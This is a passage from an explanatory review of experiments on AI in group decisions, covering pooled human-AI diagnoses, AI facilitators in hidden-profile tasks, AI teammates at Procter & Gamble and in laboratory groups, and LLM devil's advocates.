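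In an invented example, a doctor's and a model's lists of diagnoses count equally. The doctor lists pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) first and pneumonia second. The model lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and pulmonary embolism third. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points, pulmonary embolism 1.33 and heart failure 0.5, so the group's first diagnosis is pneumonia. The group reaches this result without any persuasion and without the doctor seeing the model's list.

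The mixed groups were more accurate than individual doctors, single models, or groups of only doctors or only models. Replacing one doctor in a group with either of the two best models improved the result. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little.

Adding a doctor could improve on the five models combined, even though the combined models outperformed 85% of the doctors, because doctors and models missed different diagnoses. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, an individual doctor still named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When a doctor left it out, the models named it in 31% to 51% of cases.

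Open questions also help because agreement between judges is better evidence that they are right. Two judges who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, but with thousands of possible diagnoses, their wrong answers will often differ. This may partly explain why mixed groups beat the models here, while the tree did not beat the AI in the six yes-or-no datasets.

The size of the benefit may not carry over to current models. The study used models from 2023 and early 2024, and a stronger model misses fewer diagnoses that doctors could catch. Doctors could submit as few as one diagnosis, while the models always gave five, which makes the doctors look worse on any measure that credits the whole list. The groups existed only in the researchers' calculations. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* adds that the study used written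 cases instead of real patients and covered diagnosis but not treatment.

### Decisions that cannot be pooled

Pooling requires answers that someone can match or count. Medicine has a catalogue of diagnoses, but product strategies and reorganisation plans have no equivalent. The parts of a plan also depend on one another, so combining the most popular parts of two good plans may produce a bad one. Treatment can raise the same difficulty. Bokov and colleagues point out that a second medical opinion may reveal missing information or change the treatment while the diagnosis stays the same, and that it isn't always clear which of two opinions was more accurate.

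The question must also have a right answer, even if it only becomes known later. If members of a hiring panel disagree about whether to value experience or potential, neither side is making an error that the other could cancel out. A vote would settle the matter without making the choice more accurate. Giving an AI a vote would let it help set the employer's priorities.

A vote also provides no reasons for the decision. An employer may owe a rejected applicant an explanation, and a two-to-one vote doesn't provide one, so someone still has to examine the evidence and write down why the decision was right.

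Separate judgements are of little use if they are all based on the same faulty material. If an assistant's summary omits a candidate's two years in a similar job, everyone who relies on it may independently reject her, and their agreement will look convincing. The first person and the AI should therefore each work from the original documents.

Combining votes also does not bring together the facts that each person knows. In the earlier hidden-profile example, the whole panel saw one candidate's lively interview, but the evidence for a better candidate was split among the three members. Each member, judging alone, would choose the candidate who interviewed well. An AI with only the interview notes would probably do the same. Under the tree's rules, the first person and the AI would agree, the decision would stand, and nobody would ask the other two members what they knew.

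## An assistant that runs the discussion without knowing the answer

A panel has to discuss facts that only one member knows before it can use them. An AI assistant can try to bring these facts out without having any view on the candidates. Two large experiments published in late 2026 tested such assistants. Both changed how groups talked, but only one helped them choose better.

### Three cities and thirty facts

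In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a Microsoft Research study, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five to choose which of three fictional cities, Eldoron, Myloria or Cragnio, should host an international sports event. There were ten facts about each city, scored +1 if favourable (such as friendly residents), -1 if unfavourable (such as high humidity) and 0 if neutral. Eldoron was clearly the best choice when all 30 facts were counted.

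The researchers gave each member a brief with only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, and chose the facts so that every brief favoured Myloria.

| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| First member's brief | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second member's brief | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Each of the other three briefs | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the facts in all five briefs | 0 | 2 | 2 |

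All five members knew Eldoron was humid, but five of its seven advantages, including its easy public transport, each appeared in only one brief. Myloria's advantages all appeared in at least two briefs, while two of its three drawbacks each appeared in only one. If the members voted without talking, Myloria would win 5–0, even though everyone had read their brief correctly. If they discussed only what they all knew, Eldoron would come last.

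This is a hidden-profile task, a method Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) summarises Stasser and Titus's findings. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option, compared with only 18% when the same information was split among the members.

Pooling more of the private facts usually helps. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which the amount of private information that groups pooled correlated at 0.56 with the quality of their decisions. But people give more weight to facts that support the option they already prefer. The paper also cites an estimate that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly after exchanging everything they knew. A facilitator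 therefore has to get the facts into the discussion and get people to use them.

### More facts, but no better choices

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people online, formed 281 groups, and gave each group ten minutes to discuss the cities by text chat. Some groups had no facilitator. The researchers sent some groups a single message at the start, telling them that people might have different information and asking them to share it. Other groups had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o.

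Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither received any facts about the cities. GPT-4o read the transcript and posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

| | No facilitator | One-time message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
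| The facts discussed favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. They did not send more messages, so the extra facts did not simply come from longer discussions. Some of the gain probably came from members who would otherwise have contributed nothing. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did so.

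But groups with GPT-4o did not choose better. They picked Eldoron 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without a facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the number of groups, runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6. GPT-4o may therefore have made decisions worse, but a large improvement is unlikely.

The problem was largely how groups used the facts. The facts discussed gave Eldoron the highest score in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, but only 23% chose it. At least 40% of these groups therefore discussed enough evidence to favor Eldoron and still picked another city. Across all groups, a point for or against Myloria was associated with an 86% larger shift in the choice between the two cities than a point for or against Eldoron. This is consistent with people staying attached to their first preference,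 although the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

Choosing Myloria may not have been a mistake. The researchers never told participants that each advantage counted as one point. In a separate survey, people mostly agreed with the researchers about which facts were favourable, unfavourable or neutral, but they wouldn't necessarily give them equal weight. Someone could reasonably think that Myloria's eager volunteers matter more to a sports event than Eldoron's comfortable breezes. Alsobay and colleagues accept that the scoring is only a benchmark. It is more useful for comparing the four kinds of group than for deciding how many groups were irrational.

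Participants rated GPT-4o higher than the human facilitators for encouraging people to share information and for summarising it, but they also found it more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans, so they took up much more of the screen and more of the ten minutes. Some people welcomed a direct request to contribute, while others felt singled out.

### Stepping in only when it seems useful

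Córdova and colleagues designed a facilitator that posts only when a message seems likely to help. In their study, groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and publications. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and participants had to show they understood this rule before starting. Candidate A was therefore the best choice, with four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each.

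Each member saw four attributes that everyone saw and two that no one else saw. The first member's facts favoured A, the second's favoured B and the third's favoured C. Only the first member knew that A was exceptional at both teaching and mentorship. The other two needed both facts to work out that A was best, and the second also needed to learn from the third that A had an exceptional record of collaboration.

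The facilitator used GPT-5 in two steps. Whenever someone posted, the model first gave a score from 0 to 100 to three possible responses:

- A summary scored higher when the group was discussing several things at once or repeating itself.
- A nudge to a quiet member scored higher when someone had said nothing for the last eight to ten messages, or had not mentioned any specific attribute.
- A devil's-advocate message scored higher when the group agreed quickly and nobody raised an objection.

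If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that response in fewer than 75 words. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the draft and scored the conversation again. The scoring instructions also discouraged stepping in at the very start or repeating the same kind of response too soon.

If two members settle on B within a minute and the third has only written "sounds good", the model might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 75 and a devil's-advocate message at 90. The facilitator would then send the devil's-advocate message, arguing for A or C. Because it doesn't have the right answer, it would challenge quick agreement on A in the same way.

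When a group shared one assistant, the assistant knew which attributes each member had private information about, but not the ratings. It could therefore ask the member who knew about teaching, instead of asking whether anyone had anything to add. Nicholson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups shared more information and chose better when it was clearer who knew what. A hiring panel could give its assistant a similar list of who had called the referees and who had marked the work samples.

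### Private and shared assistants did equally well

Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 groups to have no assistant, a private assistant for each member, or one assistant that posted to the whole group.

| | No assistant | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members voted for the right candidate | 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
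| Private facts revealed about that candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Members who saw a nudge | None | 22% | 59% |
| Members who saw a devil's-advocate message | None | 56% | 76% |

Each format raised the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate by 24 percentage points. With 46 groups in each condition, the true difference between the formats could be as large as about 20 points either way, so the identical results don't show that they work equally well.

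Groups with a shared assistant revealed significantly more private facts about the right candidate than groups without one, but groups with private assistants did not. Groups with private assistants repeated facts that everyone already knew about half as often as groups without an assistant, after adjusting for how much they discussed. With a shared assistant, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance. The two formats did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that shared assistants are better at bringing out new facts or that private ones are better at reducing repetition.

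People preferred the shared assistant to private ones. They rated it higher on all eight questions about the assistant, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference, 0.56 points on a five-point scale, was in whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with private assistants disliked that each member received different messages. But whether the assistant was shared or private made no significant difference to how people rated the discussion itself or how demanding they found the task.

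A private nudge can spare a quiet member some embarrassment, but the rest of the group can't see it. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes this as a recurring tension in the design of such assistants, along with the tension between stepping in without a request and leaving the group in control. One possible compromise is to post summaries to everyone and send nudges privately. Alsobay and colleagues suggest adding private messages to a shared assistant, but neither experiment tested this combination.

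### Better choices or just more agreement?

The extra facts explain little of the improvement that Córdova and colleagues found. The researchers counted how many members of each group had seen enough exceptional ratings to know that A was ahead by the end of the discussion. In 23 of the 46 groups with a shared assistant, at least two members had seen enough, compared with 18 of the groups without an assistant and 13 of the groups with private assistants.

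If the groups with a shared assistant had only been as successful as groups without one whose members had seen the same amount of evidence, 16 or 17 of them would have agreed on A, instead of 26. The assistant seems to have helped even where the evidence had not spread. Among groups in which at most one member had seen enough to prefer A, 45% of those with either kind of assistant agreed on A, compared with 21% of those without. These comparisons use small numbers of groups and can't establish cause, but they suggest that disclosure was not the main reason for the gain.

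Córdova and colleagues suggest that private assistants may have helped groups act correctly on limited knowledge. For example, if a colleague mentioned a fact that counted against a member's favourite, an assistant might repeat it, making it harder to ignore. The experiment did not test this.

It is also possible that the assistants mainly helped groups agree. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, so two votes for A and one for B counted as a failure. Groups with an assistant posted almost 60% more messages expressing agreement, and they had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for some candidate.

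A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30 of the 46 groups without an assistant voted unanimously and half of those chose A, which would give the 15 successes observed. If an assistant raised the number of unanimous groups to 41 and half of those still chose A, there would be 20 or 21 successes. More agreement would then account for almost half of the actual gain, even though unanimous groups were no more likely to choose A.

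More agreement can be useful, since a panel has to recommend somebody, but it can also hide a disagreement that the employer would want to know about. Counting both the groups in which at least two members chose A and the groups that agreed on B or C would help to show whether the groups judged better or only agreed more.

### Why did only one assistant help?

Chance probably doesn't explain the different results. The rough interval for the effect on the city choice is -23 to +6 points for GPT-4o and +7 to +41 points for both formats of the GPT-5 assistant combined. But the experiments differed in many ways at once.

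| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | Five | Three |
| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
| Rule for the best option | Not stated | Most exceptional ratings |
| Payment | The same for everyone | Bonus for a unanimous right choice |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds | When a response scored above 70 |
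| Instructions to challenge the group | No | Yes |
| Measure of success | City that most members reported as the group's choice | Unanimous vote for the right candidate |

The explanation with the best independent support is that members of the city groups all started with the same wrong preference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this effect without AI by having 135 groups of three choose among four pilots. Only 7% of the groups chose the right pilot when all three members began with the same wrong favourite. That rose to 26% when members disagreed but nobody favoured the right pilot, and to 62% when they disagreed and one member did favour the right pilot.

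Disagreement made groups talk longer and discuss more of the facts, and a member who already favoured the right pilot brought up more of the evidence for that pilot. In the city groups, nobody's facts favoured Eldoron, so no member was already inclined to take up new evidence for it. In the hiring groups, one member had a reason to argue for A from the beginning, and an assistant could build on that.

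Still, this explanation is incomplete. Without an assistant, groups in the two experiments succeeded at almost the same rate (31% and 33%), so the hiring task was not obviously easier. But the experiments measured success differently, which makes the rates hard to compare. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to give the same assistant to groups that share a wrong favourite and groups that don't.

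The scoring rule may also have mattered. GPT-5 was told to list in its summaries how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so the summary was effectively a running score that would reveal the answer, even though the assistant did not know it. GPT-4o also kept track of pros and cons, but its groups had no rule for turning them into a decision.

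Two earlier experiments make this plausible. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, individuals were more likely to identify the best option after listing and organising all the information about each one. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave group members common criteria and paid them for good choices, but most groups still picked a worse option. People may therefore need help applying a clear rule, even when they are paid to choose well. No experiment has tested the running score separately from the assistant's other messages, so its contribution remains a guess.

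The evidence on timing is weaker. Some participants in the city experiment complained of repetitive interruptions and of feeling rushed. A facilitator that speaks only when it has a reason to might avoid this. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, simulated agents that inferred from chat messages what each team member believed. Without interventions, the agents identified the culprit in a mystery 77% of the time. Random interventions raised this to 79%, and targeted ones to 82%. This suggests that when and to whom an assistant speaks matters, but the interventions were not tested on people.

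Yan and Gurkan (2023) tested timing with people in *It Depends on the Timing*. Teams made better decisions when a chatbot gave them important facts in the first half of a discussion rather than the second. But that chatbot supplied missing information, which neither facilitator did. To learn whether adaptive timing improves decisions, researchers would need to compare the same GPT-5 messages with and without a fixed schedule.

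The newer model, GPT-5, might also have helped, but nobody has tested it and GPT-4o on the same task. GPT-4o was already good at getting people to share facts, so any advantage of GPT-5 would probably have come from better summaries or arguments. Group size is another possible reason, since hearing from everyone is easier in a group of three. However, Nicholson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which varying group size improved neither information sharing nor decisions.

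A third experiment, reported in Hsu's (2026) master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, also tested groups of three on a hidden-profile task. An AI agent in each group's chat asked for information, summarised it, did both or did not intervene. When the agent asked for information, people revealed more private facts but made worse decisions. People found the summaries helpful, but these did not improve decisions either. The groups whose agent did not intervene were the most accurate.

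Hsu thinks that asking for facts without organising them overloaded people and made them feel less in control. Doing both partly offset these effects, which supports combining different kinds of help, as Córdova and colleagues did. But the result also shows that an AI facilitator won't necessarily help a small group decide better.

### From the laboratory to a real panel

Participants in both large experiments were strangers who met once in a text chat. The hiring discussions typically lasted less than eight minutes. Members of a real panel know each other and have to keep working together, so a junior employee may ignore a nudge to contradict the head of department. In a spoken meeting, an assistant would also have to interrupt someone or put its message on a screen that people might not be watching.

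The facts were also unusually easy to share. A participant could type "A is exceptional at teaching" and nobody had a reason to dispute it. On a real panel, one member may think a candidate was evasive while another thinks she was nervous. An assistant can make sure the group hears both impressions, but it can't add them up like ratings. Panel members may also have reasons to withhold information, such as wanting a friend to get the job.

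Both tasks also had a best option that the researchers could identify by counting. Córdova and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their facilitator would help when there is no right answer or no decisive fact for the group to bring up.

The analysis of the hiring experiment also leaves out 48 groups, mostly because someone didn't cast a final vote. The researchers set the exclusion rules in advance, but if an assistant affected who stayed to the end, excluding these groups could have influenced the comparison.

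Neither experiment shows how an AI facilitator compares with a good human one. The human facilitators in the city experiment were ordinary participants with brief instructions, and the hiring experiment had no human facilitators. For many teams, the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator is no facilitator. In an online directory that Alsobay and colleagues checked, professional facilitators in the United States typically charged $1,500 to $3,000 a day.

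But panels have simpler alternatives that don't require AI. One is to exchange facts before anyone says which option they prefer. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of the groups that had to do this found the best option, compared with 7% of those that shared their preferences first. The hiring experiment did not compare its assistant with such a rule or with a simple scoring sheet, so it is unclear how much of the benefit required a language model.

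Córdova and colleagues also warn that groups could get used to the assistant and lose some of their ability to organise a discussion themselves. Their experiment could not measure this because each group met only once. A longer study could give the same groups the assistant for several weeks, then remove it and check whether members still ask each other what they know.

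## An assistant as a member of the team: Procter and Gamble and small laboratory groups

An assistant that joins a team as a member can contribute its own ideas, facts and arguments, whereas a facilitator can only draw out what the group already knows. Researchers have tried this with hundreds of employees at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, and with small groups in laboratories. The employees wrote better proposals with AI but seem to have become worse at choosing among their own ideas. In some of the laboratory groups, people responded less to one another or felt less safe disagreeing.

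### A day of product development

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report a field experiment with 791 Procter & Gamble employees between May and July 2024. Participants worked in research and development (R&D) or commercial roles in the company's baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care businesses in Europe and the Americas. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair worked remotely and combined one person from R&D with one from the commercial side, as the company's own teams usually do at this stage.

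The AI was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July workshop. Before starting, the people who had the AI received an hour's training in using it, so the training may explain part of their results. But only 38% of them used the prompts the trainers suggested, and those who did performed no better than the rest.

Each person or pair worked on a real problem from their own business, such as a need for a new product or new packaging. They came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. The best proposals would go to the leaders of the business. Experts rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether they had used AI. Proposals received an average of more than three ratings each.

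| | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. They scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, but a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from -0.09 to +0.35, so they could have done slightly worse than the pairs or clearly better.

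The evidence that AI helps pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but this difference could be due to chance (the interval is roughly -0.10 to +0.40). They also scored almost the same as individuals with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the first teammate, human or AI, brings most of the gain in average quality and the next one adds less.

The experiment had no proposals written by AI alone, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. This gap matters because in many final proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. The participants may have shaped those sentences with careful prompts, or GPT-4 might have done nearly as well without them.

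Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, at about 900 words compared with 381 for people working alone without it. Among proposals written without AI, the researchers found no link between length and ratings. But most of those proposals were much shorter, so evaluators could still have been impressed by very detailed ones. The five initial ideas were also of higher quality with AI before anyone had developed them, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

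### Technical ideas, commercial ideas and exceptional ones

People who worked alone without AI mostly proposed ideas from their own side of the business. Evaluators rated proposals from R&D staff as more technical than those from commercial staff, but this difference disappeared when people used AI. Quality did not depend significantly on how technical a proposal was, so the change does not seem to have made the proposals worse.

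Pairs without AI tended to produce either a technical proposal or a commercial one, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues take as a sign that one member's view had prevailed. Pairs with AI produced more proposals in between. The evidence for this is thin. On a measure of how far results split into two clusters, pairs without AI scored 0.564, only slightly above the 0.556 that a flat distribution with no clusters would score. Pairs with AI scored 0.482.

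AI also helped employees who seldom work on new products. Those who worked alone scored 0.32 standard deviations higher with AI than without it. Pairing two of them without AI made almost no difference, though that estimate is very uncertain.

Proposals written with AI were more similar to one another in meaning, which may be a drawback. A company that asks 100 teams for ideas presumably wants 100 different ones. If every team asks the same model, each may get a good proposal, but the company may have fewer distinct ideas to choose from.

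Pairs with AI had the largest share of exceptional proposals. About 19 of their 126 proposals reached the top 10%, compared with 9 of the 154 from individuals without AI, a statistically significant difference. Pairs with AI did not differ significantly from pairs without AI (11 of 115) or individuals with AI (12 of 155). A company that cares mainly about a few outstanding ideas, as Procter & Gamble did, therefore has some reason to keep people working in pairs, but the evidence is not conclusive.

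### Better ideas, worse choices

The evaluators judged how good each written proposal seemed, and nobody knows which products would have sold, so the ratings do not show that AI helped anyone make a correct decision. The closest thing to a decision was choosing which of the five ideas to develop.

Pairs without AI chose the best of their own ideas, as rated by evaluators, about 50% of the time. Individuals and pairs with AI did so only about 37% of the time, compared with about 20% for a random choice. The gap in quality between the best and worst idea was about the same in all four groups, so AI doesn't seem to have made the ideas harder to tell apart.

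An invented example shows how people could choose worse and still end up with a better idea. Suppose a pair without AI has ideas worth 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 points, and AI raises each by one point. If the pair picks its best idea half the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random, it ends up with 6 points on average. With AI and a 37% chance of picking the best idea, it averages about 6.7. With AI and the original 50% chance, it would average 7, so the pair lost about a quarter of the possible gain by choosing worse.

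This suggests using AI to produce ideas and then having people choose among them without it, but the experiment did not test that combination. The researchers don't know whether participants consulted the AI when choosing. They suggest that a favorable response from the AI may have made people less critical, or that people understand an idea less well when they didn't come up with it. The analysis was exploratory, and "best" here means only what the evaluators preferred.

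The result is still a warning for a hiring panel, because an assistant cannot improve the people who have applied. At Procter & Gamble, better ideas more than made up for worse choices, but if an assistant makes a panel worse at choosing among applicants, there is no similar gain to make up for it.

The employees did not become overconfident, unlike the people who used a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. Those with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top 10% than people working alone without it, although their proposals were better. They also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy during the task. These reactions may not last, since they followed a single day of remote work, mostly with strangers. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School, which helped fund the research, though the researchers state that they kept full independence.

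### What the AI member knows

A task with a right answer gives a clearer test of decisions. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 teams, with 215 people in total, a hidden-profile task. The AI member was based on ChatGPT and, unlike the facilitators in the city and hiring experiments, it had facts about the options. The researchers compared three arrangements:

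- Human teams worked without AI, and each member had only some of the facts.
- Teams with "centralised" AI knowledge had an AI member that held the relevant facts in one place.
- Teams with "asymmetric" AI knowledge had an AI member that, like the people, held only part of the picture.

Teams whose AI had centralised knowledge made more accurate decisions than human teams. Teams whose AI had only part of the picture did not.

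Zercher and colleagues explain this through imbalances in how teams handle information. Three are well known in human teams, which bargain over the options they preferred at the start, talk mostly about facts that everyone has, and rely on facts that somebody else can confirm. An AI with centralised knowledge reduced these imbalances, and its teams trusted it and used its information well. An AI with partial knowledge reduced them only moderately and introduced new ones. Its teams mistrusted it, handled its information poorly and concentrated on criticising it.

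On a hiring panel, the first kind of assistant would have every application, reference and work sample. The second might have only the CVs and one referee's letter, and so might favour the same wrong candidate as the panel. If members then mistrust it, they may rightly reject its recommendation but also ignore the one useful fact in the letter. A panel could avoid some of this confusion by listing which documents the assistant has seen.

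The explanation is less certain than the difference in accuracy. Zercher and colleagues inferred it from surveys, videos of the discussions and chat records, so they can't show that mistrust caused the failures. Teams may also have mistrusted the AI because its answers were poor. The result doesn't show that a team needs an AI member to benefit from a complete file, either. The experiment did not include a person with all the facts, who might have helped just as much.

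### Do groups rely on AI less than individuals?

A group has more people who might notice that the AI is wrong. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, tested whether this protects the group. Forty-six master's students were given 19 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles, including the first nine, which gave the students a reason to trust it before it made any errors.

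Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Then 22 students saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer by themselves. The others worked in groups of four. Some groups saw the advice before discussing the puzzle, and others saw it after agreeing on an answer.

| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 68% |
| Individuals with AI | 69% |
| Groups that discussed first | 75% |
| Groups that saw the AI's advice first | 79% |

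Groups gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one less often than individuals did. They were not significantly more likely than individuals to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Groups that discussed the puzzle first relied on the AI least, but they did slightly worse than groups that saw its advice first. Natali and colleagues suspect that early agreement made the discussion-first groups dismiss good advice. Those groups also had only one minute left to consider the advice, while the other groups had two minutes to discuss the puzzle with the advice available.

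Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improves performance more than AI does. But by their own counts, the groups that discussed first improved more after the AI's advice, when their errors fell from 32 to 19, than after discussion, when they fell from 38 to 32. The last step also gave these groups more time to think, so the AI's advice may not explain all of the later improvement.

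The study is far too small to settle the question. Neither kind of group did significantly better than the AI alone, and the paper reports six groups although its statistics imply seven. Logic puzzles also favour groups because a member who has the right answer can usually prove it to the others, which is seldom possible when a member suspects that the AI has misjudged a candidate.

### When the AI does most of the talking

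An AI member can also change how the people in a group treat each other. In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues published a study of this effect among undergraduates at one university. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, describes the study's design and disputes how far its results apply.

The researchers compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes in a text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model, which took part as a team member called "Clever Lamarr".

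The AI wrote more than anyone else, but its messages contained the least new information and mostly followed from its own earlier ones. Students in these teams responded less to one another than students in the all-human teams did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status in the group. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. These differences appeared almost immediately.

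An earlier study, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025), found a similar pattern with GPT-4. The AI often took the lead in planning and guiding the group's decisions, but in a socially detached way.

Graffius points out a weakness in the 2026 study's comparison. The teams with AI had two people and the others had three, so each student working with AI had one human partner instead of two. The researchers used measures per student to allow for this, but a conversation between two people differs from one among three in other ways. Adding the AI to a team of three, or comparing the teams with AI to pairs of students without it, would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having one fewer person.

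The researchers also did not vary how much the AI wrote, so they can't show that its dominance made students feel less valued. Perhaps students who felt left out wrote less, which left more of the chat to the AI. The study found a social downside, but without a strong measure of decision quality, the researchers can't tell whether the teams made worse decisions.

The contrast with Procter & Gamble may come from how people used the AI. The employees asked for its help when they wanted it and reported more positive feelings, while the students had it in the conversation whether or not they wanted its opinion. Nobody has tested the two arrangements side by side, but a team whose assistant can post in a shared channel without being asked is closer to the students' arrangement.

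### The AI's words and the group's attention

An assistant can influence a conversation that people have after they stop using it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, asked 97 people to answer customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT either warm or formal. Afterwards, in a conversation with a researcher, participants described how a team should handle such complaints.

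People who have just discussed complaints will naturally use words such as "response", so the researchers compared two counts for each remark a participant made. They counted the words it shared with that participant's own ChatGPT conversation, and the words it shared with the conversation of someone who had used the other version. Remarks shared an average of 3.00 words with the participant's own conversation and 2.79 with the other person's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about one extra word in every five remarks.

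In a second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle by video call for 40 minutes while a "Puzzle Master," presented as an AI, gave hints. The hints were recordings played at fixed times in either a human-sounding or a robotic voice. Half of the teams heard helpful hints, and the other half heard misleading or irrelevant ones.

After a hint, the share of mentions in which teams used the AI's name for an important part of the puzzle rose by about 6 percentage points. Teams also talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned. Teams given unhelpful hints mostly resisted the AI's names for the important parts but still picked up its names for minor details. The AI had these effects even though 77% of participants did not regard it as a member of the team.

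The effect on attention probably matters more to a decision than the choice of words. If an assistant mentions one candidate's employment gap, the hiring panel is likely to discuss it next, even if nobody trusts the assistant's overall judgement. Warning the panel not to follow the assistant's recommendations would not prevent this.

The influence may not be specific to AI. Hints are supposed to direct attention, and no team in the experiment received the same hints from a person. Riedl and colleagues accept that a written instruction sheet would probably have similar effects. They argue that a manager has less control over a chatbot, because a manager can review an instruction sheet in advance but can't check every phrase a chatbot will use.

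### An AI that argues against the group

If an AI can direct a group's attention, it could point the group towards objections that nobody wants to raise. Groups have long used a human devil's advocate for this, with mixed success. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the problems. People who play the part often don't believe what they are arguing. They also risk annoying powerful colleagues, and they can't speak for a member who disagrees but has kept quiet.

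In 2024, Chiang and colleagues gave the role to a language model. Such a system follows the discussion, identifies the view that is gaining support, and generates questions that challenge it. For example, it might produce a question about what would happen if the favourite's main strength did not matter in the new job. The model can challenge a senior manager in this way because it has no career to protect.

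An assistant playing devil's advocate opposes whatever the group favours, so its disagreement is no evidence that the group is wrong. Only its arguments can be evidence, and a fluent argument against the right choice could do harm. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups chose the right candidate more often with an assistant that sometimes played devil's advocate. But the assistant also wrote summaries and nudges, so it is unclear how much the objections helped.

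### Support for a junior among seniors

Lee and colleagues tested whether such a system could help someone with little power who disagrees with everyone else. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to make a bold choice, so the junior usually disagreed with the other three. The seniors would also decide whether the junior received a bonus, which gave the junior a reason to keep quiet.

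Every group discussed one of the two questions without AI and the other with one of two systems, both based on GPT-4o. In the first system, the AI posted its own counterargument after every eight messages, acknowledging the majority's view before gently questioning it.

The second system added a private channel. The junior could send the AI an objection, which the AI would reword and post as its own. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that the seniors could not tell which messages came from the junior. Only the junior knew the channel existed. Juniors felt less safe with this system, although the researchers had expected them to feel safer.

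| Juniors' average results | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | With the private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

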